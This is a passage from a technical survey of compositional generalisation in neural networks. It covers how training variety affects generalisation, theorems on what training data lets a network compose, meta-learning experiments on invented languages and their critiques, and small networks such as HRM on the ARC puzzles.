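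Training on many combinations is not always enough either. Pruthi and colleagues' direct models trained on 80% of the sequences of letter maps and scored 0% on the rest. Redhardt and colleagues' modules combine by addition, so their order does not matter and a network can process them all at once. Colour and shape are similarly independent. Neither task requires a network to compute a hidden intermediate result and feed it into another operation, which is where the direct models failed.

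### When the attributes are not known in advance

The grid and diffusion experiments provide strong evidence that variety has a causal effect. The researchers chose which combinations each network saw and kept the total number of images fixed, so the extra accuracy cannot come from more data. However, the test also changes, because a training set with more combinations leaves fewer to test. In the grid of digits and colours, the 20 combinations held out at k = 8 are a subset of the 60 held out at k = 4. Those 20 might be easier, but that is unlikely to explain a rise from 66% to 95%.

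This result is much harder to apply outside such experiments, most of which vary two or three attributes that the researchers chose and labelled in advance. Nobody has a complete list of the attributes in ordinary photographs or text, so nobody can calculate what share of their combinations a training set contains. Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge that finding suitable training sets for real-world data remains an open problem.

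In ordinary data collection, a larger sample usually contains more different combinations, which may be why more data sometimes helps. In *-CFQ*, larger training sets continued to reduce errors on new combinations of grammatical rules, although the task remained difficult at every size.

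## Theory: what training data allows a network to compose

The experiments so far show that training on varied combinations helps, but not why it helps or how much variety is enough. Several theorems answer these questions for particular kinds of task. Each assumes that the task and the learner share a particular structure, and derives which combinations the training data must include.

### Why a perfect fit is not enough

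Suppose a network has learned a function h that agrees with the true function f on every training combination. Ahuja and Mansouri (2024), in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, point out that h could still equal f + c on all other combinations, for some constant c. The training error would be zero, and more examples of the same combinations would not reveal the mistake.

A guarantee therefore has to exclude functions like h. This is usually done by limiting what the learner can represent, so that any two functions that fit the training data must also agree elsewhere. A network may still generalise without such a limit because, as Ahuja and Mansouri note, training won't necessarily find a bad solution just because one exists.

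### Filling in a 4 × 4 grid

Uselis and colleagues proved their result about two combinations per value for networks with an exact linear factorisation. If uᵢ is the vector for colour i and vⱼ the vector for shape j, the vector for the combination is

xᵢⱼ = uᵢ + vⱼ.

Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, and each occurs in two training combinations. The table shows one number from each vector, with question marks for the unseen combinations.

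| | Square | Circle | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 11 | 21 | ? | ? |
| Blue | ? | 23 | 53 | ? |
| Green | ? | ? | 54 | 74 |
| Yellow | 18 | ? | ? | 78 |

The circles show that red contributes 2 less than blue. A blue triangle has 53, so a red triangle must have 51. In symbols,

x(red, triangle) = x(red, circle) − x(blue, circle) + x(blue, triangle),

because blue and circle cancel out. The same method fills every other gap, and larger grids only need longer chains.

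The grid does not determine the separate contributions of colour and shape. Adding 5 to every colour and subtracting 5 from every shape would leave all the sums unchanged. The published proof therefore incorrectly describes its 2n equations as independent. In the grid above, alternately adding and subtracting the eight known numbers around the ring always gives zero, so only seven of the eight equations are independent. The result still holds, because such a shift does not affect the sums. Uselis and colleagues also remove the ambiguity by centring the vectors so that those for each attribute add up to zero.

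To name the colour and shape in a new image, a classifier must also split the sum back into its parts. Uselis and colleagues therefore assume that the colour and shape vectors together span 2n − 1 dimensions (seven here), so that after centring, each sum splits in only one way.

Training on two combinations per value is not always enough. Suppose red and blue occur only with squares and circles, and green and yellow only with triangles and stars, so that each value still occurs in two combinations. Adding 5 to red and blue and subtracting 5 from square and circle changes none of the eight training sums but raises the prediction for a red triangle by 5. The training data therefore do not determine that prediction. A single example of a red triangle would link the two blocks and determine the rest of the grid.

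The theorem also assumes that the unseen combinations follow the same sums. The networks that Uselis and colleagues trained came close to this only when they were trained on more than about 75% of the combinations. The theorem explains how little data a classifier needs once a network's vectors have this form, but not how a network could learn such vectors from two combinations per value. When they applied the method to pretrained networks, the best one predicted at least one attribute in each dataset with over 90% accuracy, but none was perfect.

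### Parts that combine by a known rule

Many parts do not simply add up. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, consider any function of the form

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)).

In their example, z₁ and z₂ each describe the position, shape, size and colour of one object. The functions φ₁ and φ₂ each draw one object, and C lays one drawing over the other.

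The first condition, compositional support, requires every setting of each part in the test to occur somewhere in training. The training set can meet this condition by varying one object at a time while the other stays fixed. But if the front object always hides the same piece of the back one, the pictures contain no information about that piece. The second condition, sufficient support, therefore requires enough variation to show every pixel of the back object at least once for each of its settings.

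The theorem applies to a learner that already has the right C. If the training data meets both conditions, the functions are smooth enough, and the learned parts match the true ones at one starting point, then a learner that fits the training data perfectly is also correct on all combinations. The proof is easiest to follow when C is addition, because changing one object then changes the picture in a way that depends only on that object. The training data therefore determines the effect of every small change, and adding up these effects from the starting point recovers the whole part.

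Wiedemer and colleagues compared a network that drew the objects separately and then overlaid them with a network of similar size that drew the whole picture at once. They scored the pictures with R², which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always drawing the average picture. The first network scored 0.957 on combinations like those in training and 0.951 over all combinations. The second scored 0.948 on combinations like those in training but −0.500 over all combinations. When the second network was trained on a random sample of all combinations, it scored 0.931, which shows that it could represent the full set of pictures.

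Removing a range of positions for one object caused errors exactly in that range. However, a version of the first network that allowed transparency scored 0.979 over all combinations, even though no training set could give it sufficient support. The conditions therefore guarantee generalisation, but a network can sometimes generalise without them. A bigger limitation is that the researchers built the overlay rule into the network. They acknowledge that for language, a network would have to learn the rule.

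### Modules that never meet

*Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) studies the weighted sums of modules that Redhardt and colleagues later used. A teacher network generates the tasks, and a student network of the same design learns from examples without being told which modules a task uses.

Suppose there are six modules, and the training tasks combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. The training set has compositional support because every module occurs in it, but a student that fits all these tasks perfectly may still fail on a task that combines 1 with 6. Each module's grid of numbers has one row for each hidden unit, and the student can learn the rows in any order, provided that modules that occur together use the same order. Modules 1 to 3 never occur with modules 4 to 6, so the two groups may use different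 orders. If they do, adding modules 1 and 6 combines rows that do not match.

Training tasks that combine 3 with 4 solve the problem by forcing both groups into the same order. Schug and colleagues call this second condition connected support. The two separate blocks in the 4 × 4 grid fail because they lack a similar connection.

The third condition is that the student must not be too large. A student with as many modules as there are training tasks could use one for each task and learn nothing about their common parts. If the student has the same number of modules and hidden units as the teacher, and the inputs cover the whole input space, then (with some technical conditions) zero training error implies

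min over ẑ of L(ẑ; z) = 0 for every combination z.

Here ẑ is the set of strengths assigned to the student's modules, and L is the student's error on task z. The student can therefore represent every new task exactly, but it still needs examples of the task to find the right strengths.

The number of training tasks needed grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Three tasks with different random strengths are almost always enough for each pair of modules in training, so the five pairs in the example need 15 tasks.

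The size condition is consistent with Redhardt and colleagues' finding that larger networks generalised better. The theorem shows that an oversized student can fit the training tasks without finding the modules, but such a student may still find them.

### Single items and pairs of items

Ahuja and Mansouri proved similar results for networks that process sequences. The simplest is a deep set, which transforms each item, adds the results and transforms the total:

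h(x₁, …, x_T) = ω(ψ(x₁) + … + ψ(x_T)).

Suppose the true function has the same form, with φ in place of ψ, and ω is a single layer that loses no information. If each item takes every possible value somewhere in training, then any h that fits the training data perfectly is correct for all combinations of values and for sequences of other lengths.

The proof varies one item and keeps the others fixed, so only one term in the sum changes. Therefore, apart from a fixed linear transformation, ψ and φ can differ only by a constant C. A sequence of T items would then have a total error of T × C. The totals agree in training, so C must be zero.

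In a transformer, where positions exchange information, each term in the sum depends on two items:

h(x₁, …, xᵢ) = ω((1/i) · Σⱼ ψ(xᵢ, xⱼ)).

The training data must now include every possible pair of values at any two positions, but combinations of three or more values can be new. The robot experiment with 16 tasks met a similar condition, since its tasks covered every object-container, object-button and container-button pair.

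These theorems assume unlimited data and simplified networks. The transformer version omits softmax, which standard transformers use to set how much weight each position gets.

### What substitution can reach

The results so far all rely on a formula for how the parts combine. Chang and colleagues examined what a learner can do without one, if it only replaces fragments of the input with others that have behaved the same way. They call two fragments functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training data and both give the same output in each of those contexts.

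Two inputs are linked if they differ only by equivalent fragments. The k-coverage of a training set consists of every input that a chain of these links connects to a training example. According to the coverage principle, a learner that relies only on substitution cannot be expected to answer reliably on inputs outside this set.

For the task with two random tables and a hidden intermediate symbol, Chang and colleagues also worked out how much data such a learner needs. With n symbols, handling every new combination of known table entries takes about

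N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

random examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of symbols therefore multiplies the required data by between 4 and 5.7, depending on k, while the number of possible inputs grows eightfold. In experiments with transformers, the exponent was 2.26, close to the 2.25 that the formula gives for k = 2. It stayed about the same for networks with 68 million to 1.5 billion weights.

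A network can also fail on inputs inside the coverage. Pruthi and colleagues' direct models scored 0% on held-out pairs of letter maps. The lookup method described earlier could have solved these pairs, and that method amounts to swapping one fragment for an equivalent one.

Chang and colleagues' experiments suggest a possible reason. Their networks learned slowly when few shared contexts supported a substitution, even with 50,000 passes through the data. Pruthi and colleagues used six letter maps, which provide only a handful of shared contexts, and trained for at most 200 passes.

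Substitution works less well when one symbol affects the output in two ways. If the second input symbol goes into both tables, two opening pairs with the same hidden symbol are interchangeable only if they also share that second symbol. After standard training, the networks failed to generalise fully on this task even when the training data included most possible combinations. Writing out the hidden symbol helped but did not solve the problem.

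The coverage principle limits only one way of generalising. Chang and colleagues mention two others. A network could use a general property of an operation, for example that the order of its inputs doesn't matter, or apply the same operation at several steps. Kohli and colleagues' transformers with repeated layers may generalise in the second way.

### From D tasks to Dᵀ

Suppose a task has T steps, with D possible operations at each, so that there are Dᵀ tasks. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, prove that a learner can generalise to all of them after training on about

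D · ln(100DT)

randomly chosen tasks. For 15 operations and seven steps, this is 139 tasks out of about 171 million.

The number is so small because the learner only has to see every operation at every step, not every sequence of operations. The chance that m random tasks all miss a particular operation at a particular step is (1 − 1/D)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−m/D). With m = D · ln(100DT), this upper bound is 1/(100DT). There are DT pairs of operation and step, so the chance that any of them is missing is at most 1%.

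The theorem has demanding conditions. The training examples must show the output of every step, so that the learner can identify each operation separately. The learner must choose from a finite list of candidate operations, and different operations must produce detectably different outputs. The learner must also have unlimited examples of each training task.

At test time, the learner needs examples of the new task, again with every step shown, to find out which operations the task uses. If n is the number of training tasks and c is the smallest difference between the outputs of two operations (on a scale from 0 to 1), the learner needs at least 2 · ln(100Tn)/c² examples. It then identifies every step correctly with a probability of at least 98%. Working out the operations from examples is a different ability from following an instruction that names them, which the letter-map models had to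 do.

Abedsoltan and colleagues tested transformers on parity tasks. Each task has a secret set of positions in a string of 0s and 1s, and the answer is 1 if the number of 1s at those positions is odd. Some of the models worked step by step, writing the running answer after each secret position. With 15 digits and seven secret positions, there are 6,435 possible tasks, and training these models on 122 of them was enough for over 95% accuracy on the others.

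Models that answered directly, without showing intermediate steps, did only slightly better than chance on a simpler version of the problem, no matter how many tasks they trained on. The theorem gives no advantage here because it treats a task with no visible steps as a single step, with a separate operation for every task.

The choice of training tasks also mattered. With ten digits and three secret positions, Abedsoltan and colleagues left out of training every task whose second secret position was 5. Accuracy on those tasks was 45.6%, about chance. When they instead left out every task that included both positions 4 and 6, accuracy on the omitted tasks was 96.2%. This fits the theorem, which requires each operation to occur at each step but doesn't require every pair of operations to occur together.

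On another task, translating a word through a chain of languages, the number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain, faster than the theorem predicts. Abedsoltan and colleagues suggest that small errors may build up from step to step.

### When memorising rare examples helps

A learner can memorise a part and later combine it with others. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studies this in a linear model, where each feature present adds its own weight to the answer. A few features are common, while many are so rare that they may occur only once in training.

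For example, suppose the common features A and B have weights 2 and 3, which the learner has worked out from many examples. One training example contains A and a rare feature R, and its answer is 9. To fit this example exactly, the learner must give R a weight of 7. Another contains B and a rare feature S, and its answer is 4, so S must have a weight of 1. The learner can now predict 8 for an example with R and S, although it has never seen them together. A learner that ignored these two training examples as noise would get this wrong.

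Zhou and colleagues proved that this works when the rare features are rare enough that most examples contain at most one of them. If R and S occurred only in the same example, the training data would not determine how much each contributed. Their learner uses the smallest weights that fit the training data as well as possible. If the training answers contain random noise with variance σ², the average squared error on examples that combine t features, each seen once, is at most about σ²t. Memorisation adds error because the learner also stores the noise in each rare example.

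Adding up weights is a very simple form of composition and is built into the linear model, so Zhou and colleagues also trained image networks to add up three handwritten digits, where 9 was the rarest digit. A network that processed each digit separately before combining them did well on new combinations that included a 9, while a network that processed all three images together did much worse.

They then added characters from other alphabets, each appearing only once in training. The network with separate processing could handle new pairs of these characters if it had memorised the training examples. It did much worse when strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, prevented it from memorising them.

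Composition depends on whether the network stores a reusable part or only the answer to the whole example, so fitting individual examples is not in itself evidence against it.

### The right structure may not be the one that training finds

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) separates the question of whether training can recover reusable modules from the question of when those modules will combine correctly. Most of the theorems above address the first question by giving the learner a form that matches the task. An ordinary network can represent many other functions that fit the same data, and training may find one of those instead.

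This can happen even in linear networks, which only multiply by weights and add. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) describes experiments on inputs with a compositional part and a non-compositional part. Learning the compositional part separately would have allowed the network to generalise, but the trained network did not rely on that part alone and failed to generalise systematically.

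Building the structure into the network can help. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), a network with a separate block for each input learned functions of the form χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)] and generalised far outside its training data. When the target was a bell curve, each block learned the correct quadratic function, apart from a constant shift and scale. The shift is the same harmless ambiguity as in the 4 × 4 grid.

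The built-in structure also has to suit the task. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) tested hypernetworks, which generate the weights of another network, on one-dimensional versions of the ARC puzzles. The hypernetworks had trained on transformations such as "mirror" and "fill" separately. Given examples of held-out compositions, such as mirroring and then filling, they got almost none exactly right. This result does not contradict Schug and colleagues' theorem about hypernetworks, because the theorem covers modules that combine as a weighted sum, and applying one transformation to the output of another is not generally such a sum.

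## Training on many small tasks so that networks learn to compose

Researchers can also try to teach composition through the choice of training tasks, without building structure into the network. In meta-learning, a network trains on many small tasks, each with a few examples, so that it gets better at learning new tasks of the same kind. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained an ordinary transformer in this way to work out the rules of small invented languages from only 14 examples each.

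### A new language in every episode

Each language translates invented words into rows of coloured circles. Four of the words are primitives that stand for one colour each. Three are functions that repeat or rearrange the colours of the words around them. For example:

- "dax" → RED
- "wif" → GREEN
- "lug" → BLUE
- "zup" → YELLOW
- "dax fep" → RED RED RED
- "wif blicket dax" → GREEN RED GREEN
- "dax kiki lug" → BLUE RED

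Here "fep" repeats the preceding colour three times, "blicket" puts the first colour on both sides of the second, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after. Other examples show that "kiki" applies last, so "zup blicket dax kiki lug" means BLUE YELLOW RED YELLOW. The examples show "zup" only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN, so a learner has to combine it with the functions without having seen this done.

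Training goes through a series of episodes:

1. A program draws a random grammar, which the network never sees, and uses it to produce 14 study examples and 10 queries.
2. The network receives the study examples and one query together as a single input, and writes an answer.
3. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make the right answer more likely.
4. The next episode has a different grammar, in which "dax" might mean BLUE or "repeat twice".

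Ordinary training on one language maximises p(y | x), the probability of the right answer y to a query x, while meta-learning maximises p(y | S, x), where S is the set of study examples. Since the words change meaning between episodes, storing their meanings in the weights does not help the network. A version that Willkomm and colleagues trained without the study examples got only about 6% of new queries right.

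Lake and Baroni trained a network on 100,000 grammars. They then froze its weights and tested it on new grammars, which it could learn only from the examples in its input.

### The comparison with people

Lake and Baroni compared the network with 25 people who learned the language above. The human data had already appeared in Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*. People saw two examples of each function before they had to combine functions, and the examples stayed on the screen. They got 84.3% right on single functions and 76.0% on combinations.

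| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that translate word by word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors with "kiki" that keep the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The close match in the first row is partly by design. Lake and Baroni gave 20% of the training queries wrong answers that imitated human mistakes, and chose this share to match human accuracy. The network's scores in the table come from answers sampled according to the probabilities it gave them. When it always gave its most likely answer, the best of ten training runs got every query right, which is stronger evidence that it had learned the rules.

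The human average excludes five people who failed attention checks and any stage in which a person could not reproduce the study examples. Lake and colleagues report an average of 72.0% without these exclusions. However, the network had practised on similar languages for 100,000 episodes, while the people had no such practice.

When Lake and Baroni trained the same transformer without that practice, in the usual way on the 14 examples alone, it got 0% of the queries right in all ten runs.

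Meta-learning also worked on parts of SCAN and COGS. Lake and Baroni made many episodes out of each training set by shuffling the meanings of words, so that "jump" might mean WALK in one episode and RUN in another. Compared with ordinary training of the same kind of transformer, this raised accuracy from 0.73% to 99.78% on SCAN's "jump" split and from 93.92% to 99.13% on COGS's lexical tests. But the meta-trained network scored 0% on SCAN's longer commands and on COGS's new sentence structures.

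An earlier method took a different approach. Conklin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize*, paired each batch of training sentences with a second batch of similar ones, such as "The girl changed a sandwich beside the table" and "The girl rolled a drink beside the table". If L₁ and L₂ are the errors on the two batches and θ the weights, training minimises

L₁(θ) + L₂(θ − α∇L₁(θ)).

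The second term is the error on the second batch after a small update (of size α) based on the first. An update that only memorises a phrase from the first batch is unlikely to reduce this error. The method improved accuracy on both SCAN and COGS, but its aim was to generalise better from one training set, not to learn new languages from a few examples.

### The case for an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn

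Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for a mechanism that ensures systematicity. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, argue that earlier networks failed because their training neither rewarded composition nor gave them practice at it. A network that learns SCAN in the usual way can treat "jump" as a special case without making more errors on its training commands, whereas in meta-learning, treating a word this way causes errors in every episode.

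Russin and colleagues describe the outcome as a learning procedure with a preference for compositional solutions. The network runs this procedure in its activations as it reads the examples, without changing its weights. Nobody built symbols or rules into the network, so the preference must come from training on many tasks. If such training reliably made ordinary networks systematic, connectionists would have a good candidate for the missing mechanism.

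Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) object in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that good test scores show only systematic behaviour and do not explain why human minds are always systematic. This is true of scores alone, but a training method that reliably produced systematic behaviour would show more than scores do. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), also critics, accept in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that such a method would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn's main criticism. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on how reliable meta-learning is.

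Lake and Baroni expect success when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if its queries go beyond its own study examples, but they do not expect an ordinary network to handle kinds of episode it has never practised.

### Few examples per language, many languages per rule

Willkomm and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence that a network composes:

- **Benchmark evidence** is high accuracy on new items drawn in the same way as the training items.
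- **Behavioural evidence** is continued success when a tester deliberately changes the length of the queries, the form of the rules or the way they combine.
- **Grammar-level evidence** is an explicit grammar, recovered from the network's internal workings, that predicts its answers.

They collected evidence at the first two levels. Failures at the second level can show that a network does not apply rules systematically, but success there would not prove that it has a grammar.

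At the first level, their own copy of Lake and Baroni's transformer answered 95.2% of 2,000 new queries correctly. The queries came from 200 grammars that were absent from training, but most of these closely resembled grammars in training. Two rules have the same form if they differ only in which word names the function. For example, "repeat the colour three times" is one form, whatever the word for it. Of the 200 grammars, 178 used a set of three forms that had already occurred together in training. Another 21 combined familiar forms in a new way, and one contained an unfamiliar form.

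The training grammars contained 300,000 function rules, but these took only 1,322 different forms, so each form occurred about 227 times on average, and the short ones far more often. The network saw only 14 examples of each language, but it trained on most forms many times. It could do well on a new language by recognising which familiar forms the examples illustrate and filling in the new words.

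This is much like the task-specific mappings described earlier, except that the network now fits a whole family of tasks. Giving it few examples of each task does not prevent this. The transformer got 95.1% of its training queries right when scored against the correct answers, almost the same as on new grammars, so comparing training and test accuracy does not reveal the problem. Nor is the problem meta-overfitting. *Learning with Limited Samples* (2022) describes that as learning a bias that fits the training tasks but fails on new ones because there were too few tasks. There were plenty of grammars, but they all came from the same narrow family. *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (2020) had already warned that putting a structure into the training tasks may not be enough for a network to learn it.

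More examples of a language can even make the transformer worse. All the versions Willkomm and colleagues tested got about 90% of new queries right with the usual 14 examples. With 40 examples, their own copy of the transformer fell to 2%, probably because the examples are part of the input, which becomes much longer than any in training. A recurrent network that also stored the examples in a separate memory stayed at 80 to 83%.

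### New queries in a familiar language

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a network that Lake and Baroni had released and described as perfectly systematic. They kept the study examples from the human experiment but used 100 random queries, testing each with every assignment of colours to words. The network answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

They examined one query, which in English would be "red surround green after green thrice". The right answer is GREEN GREEN GREEN RED GREEN RED. The network gave this answer for 46% of the assignments. Brenden Lake suggested shuffling the study examples in case their order was the problem, and this raised the figure to 64%. Some of the wrong answers would be right if the functions applied in a different order, but counting those as correct raises the two figures only to 70% and 86%.

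Accuracy also depended on which colour appeared only on its own in the examples. In the original order, accuracy was 62% when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. A learner that applied the rule to any colour would not show such a difference. Unfamiliarity with the grammar does not easily explain these failures, because the network had scored perfectly on it.

### Longer queries

Willkomm and colleagues found that accuracy on new queries fell from 98.4% for two-word queries to 64.5% for eight-word queries, the longest in training, then to 16.3% for nine words and below 1% for ten. These queries all had answers of at most eight colours, the limit in training. When the right answer was longer, the network almost always stopped after eight colours.

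The network evidently has trouble keeping track of long sequences. On eight-word queries without functions, where it only had to name the colours in order, it got 64.0% right when the words varied and 98.8% when they were all the same. The decline in accuracy within the trained range is therefore not mainly a failure to apply functions.

Queries of equal length are a better test of whether a network has learned a rule. Willkomm and colleagues tested seven-word queries containing a function that, like "kiki", swaps its two sides. The transformer got 74 to 78% right when one side was a single word, but 36 to 51% when both sides were longer. The rule and the number of words were the same, so the difference must come from how the words were divided between the two sides.

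### Rules of an unfamiliar form

In training, a function word always came after its first argument (a word or phrase that it acts on). It had one or two arguments, used all of them, and produced at least two colours. Willkomm and colleagues changed these properties one at a time. The transformer's input included study examples of the changed rule with their answers. The table gives the transformer's accuracy in repeating these examples and in answering new queries.

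| Rule | Study examples | New queries |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar rule with two arguments | 100% | 95% |
| Function word before its one argument | 91% | 45% |
| Function word before its two arguments | 69% | 13% |
| Three arguments | 100% | 34% |
| Repeat the first argument, ignore the second | 100% | 31% |
| Return the one argument unchanged | 38% | 6% |

The last rule should be the easiest, because if "fep" changes nothing, "dax fep" is just RED. On the simplest queries of this kind, the network scored 0%. It nearly always gave the colour twice, as the most similar training rules would require. Goodale and Mascarenhas found the same failure, and also found that the network could not learn to repeat a colour nine times.

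Where the network could not repeat the study examples, the test is weak evidence of whether it can apply a rule to new words. The rules with three arguments or an ignored argument provide better evidence, because the network repeated their study examples perfectly. Training the network to imitate human mistakes may explain part of the failure, since a version trained without them scored 66% on the rule with an ignored argument.

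As a control, Willkomm and colleagues tested the transformer on 19 rules that combined familiar components in new ways, and it got 95% right. They take this as a sign that it recombines known structures but does not infer rules. However, they acknowledge that these rules were new only in the hidden grammar. The old versions allowed phrases as arguments, while the new ones allowed only single words. But the rules were so long that the eight-colour limit almost always restricted the old versions to single words too. The examples therefore looked the same under both, much as two composition-equivalent sequences do. The 95% shows that an unfamiliar rule label does not hurt accuracy, but it is weak evidence that the network can recombine parts of rules.

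Lake and Baroni's stated limit covers most of the failures in the table, since the network had never practised such rules. But even a surprisingly small gap in practice can cause failure. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules that produce four colours, it could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although it had practised shorter and longer rules.

### Two rules in one query

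The most serious failure that Willkomm and colleagues found involves only familiar kinds of rule. They used a function f that swaps its two sides and a function g that leaves them in order. With a, b, c and d as colour words, the query "a f b g c f d" takes three steps:

1. b g c gives b c.
2. a f (b c) gives b c a.
3. (b c a) f d gives d b c a.

The transformer always correctly answered the query "a f b g c", which covers the first two steps. Given the result of those steps in the query "b c a f d", it was right 98.8% of the time, but it scored 0% on the full query. With f and g exchanged throughout, it always answered both parts correctly but got only 2.6% of the full queries right.

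Length cannot explain this, because the network correctly answered every query of the same length that used f three times. A lack of examples cannot explain it either, because the study examples showed f and g combined in both orders, and the network repeated all of them correctly. Lake and Baroni's limit also does not clearly apply, because the rules and lengths were within the range of training.

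Why the network fails is less certain. In about 80% of its answers, it reversed all four colours, as if g were another f. A version trained without human-like mistakes also scored 0%, but 54% of its answers were b a d c, the result of swapping a with b and c with d, then joining the pairs. Another 36% fitted some other grouping. So this version may have applied both functions correctly but in the wrong order, which is a narrower fault than being unable to combine them. It is still inconsistent, because the same network grouped the shorter query correctly.

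A network that could write down b c a before continuing would probably solve the full query, as the step-by-step models did with letter maps. Woydt and colleagues likewise criticise the method for requiring the network to answer in one step, without checking its rules against the examples.

### Would wider practice or a human comparison settle it?

Willkomm and colleagues argue that practice on such chains would only give the network another familiar structure, without teaching it to work out new ones. This is plausible but untested. About three-quarters of the training queries used at most one function, so the network had little practice at chaining. Redhardt and colleagues trained networks on sums of modules, and these did generalise to new combinations once their training covered enough others. A direct test would be to train a network on some three-function chains and test it on the rest.

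Spreading training more evenly across rule lengths may not be enough. Goodale and Mascarenhas trained one network on equal numbers of rules of each length from two to eight, and it struggled to generalise at all.

Nobody has tested people on the chains or the unfamiliar rules. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better than the network, and find it hard to believe that someone who had seen colours repeated three and five times would be baffled by four repetitions. The closest human data come from Lake and colleagues, who gave people a six-word query with three different functions, longer than any of the study examples. People got 72.5% right, but each function occurred only once, and the examples had shown which one applies last.

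The chains might be hard for people too. Willkomm and colleagues checked that the study examples allow only one answer, but this holds only for a learner who knows which kinds of grammar are possible. The network could learn that from its training, whereas a person would have to guess. A fair comparison would therefore also accept other groupings if the person used them consistently.

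## Small networks on the ARC puzzles

Lake and Baroni's network was trained on 100,000 grammars, and most of the rules in a new language had a form that had already appeared in training. ARC allows much less training of this kind, because each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples. Yet small networks trained from scratch now solve many of these puzzles. Their designers have partly rebuilt the large per-task training set that ARC does not provide, so a high score alone does not show that a network reuses anything from one puzzle in another.

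### A new rule for every puzzle

The AI researcher François Chollet published ARC in 2019. A puzzle usually contains three to five pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be "fill every closed outline with yellow". The solver receives a new input grid, or sometimes two or three, and has to produce the output for each. An answer is correct only if every cell is right, and the solver may submit two answers for each grid.

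The original collection, ARC-AGI-1, has 400 training puzzles and 400 public evaluation puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with 1,000 training puzzles and 120 harder puzzles for public evaluation. Both also have hidden puzzles for checking scores. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. No more than ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two of them solved it.

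ARC's creators expected solvers to learn from the training puzzles and apply that knowledge to the evaluation puzzles. A network can hardly fit a mapping from three examples the way ViTARC did from a million.

### Making 300,000 training items from three examples

Designers of small networks make up for the shortage of training examples in two ways. They first use augmentation, making altered copies of each puzzle. A grid can be rotated and mirrored into eight orientations, and the nine colours other than black can be swapped in 362,880 ways, so one puzzle has about 2.9 million variants. They then use test-time training, in which the network trains on a test puzzle's own examples before it answers. This is legitimate because every solver receives those examples.

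*Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* measures the size of the rebuilt training set as

B = D × V × P,

where D is the number of examples, V the number of variants and P the number of times the network trains on each. Three examples in 1,001 variants, with 100 presentations of each, give 300,300 training items.

These variants are much less useful than 300,300 fresh examples. If each of the three original grids contains one outline, so does every variant, whereas RE-ARC's programs would also vary the number of outlines.

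Augmentation can also give the same input two different correct outputs. If the rule is to fill green outlines with yellow, swapping yellow and red leaves an input with neither colour unchanged, but the correct filling becomes red. A network that receives only the input grid does not have enough information to choose between the two outputs. The networks described next therefore also receive a task identifier, which specifies both the puzzle and the variant.

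### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Sapient, a research laboratory in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. It has 27 million weights, and its designers reported that it solved 41% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles. The foundation that runs the benchmark tested HRM that August, and ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes how it works:

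1. The training data consists of the example pairs from 960 puzzles. These are the 400 training puzzles, the 400 evaluation puzzles and 160 puzzles from a related collection called ConceptARC.
2. A program makes up to 1,000 variants of each puzzle and gives each variant an identifier.
3. One network trains on all the pairs. It receives an input grid x and an identifier k, and predicts the output as f(x, eₖ), where eₖ is a learned vector for that identifier. It never receives the puzzle's other examples as input.
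4. At test time, the network answers every variant of the test grid. The program converts the answers back to the original colours and orientation, and a vote decides which to submit.

No test answers leaked into training. The network trained on the evaluation puzzles' examples, but never on the correct outputs for their test grids.

HRM computes f with two modules, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details, which take turns updating a shared state. An outer loop then feeds the predicted grid back in for revision until a learned signal stops it. Sapient based the two modules loosely on the brain and presented them as the source of HRM's ability.

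Because each identifier needs its own trained vector, a trained HRM cannot attempt a new puzzle. To test HRM on 100 hidden puzzles, ARC Prize therefore had to train a network on those puzzles' examples too. HRM solved 32% of the hidden puzzles and 2% of those in ARC-AGI-2. The 32% is good evidence that the whole procedure works on puzzles its designers had never seen. ARC Prize would have expected 10% or less if the designers had overfitted the method to the public puzzles. The drop from 41% on the public puzzles is hard to interpret, because nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty and chance can move a score on 100 puzzles by several points.

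### Which parts of HRM matter

ARC Prize then removed or replaced one part of HRM at a time. When it replaced the two modules with a plain transformer of the same size, the score came within about 5 points of HRM's. HRM used more computation than the transformer, which may explain some of the difference. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* also used a small plain transformer, with a learned vector for each puzzle, and reached 44% on the public puzzles.

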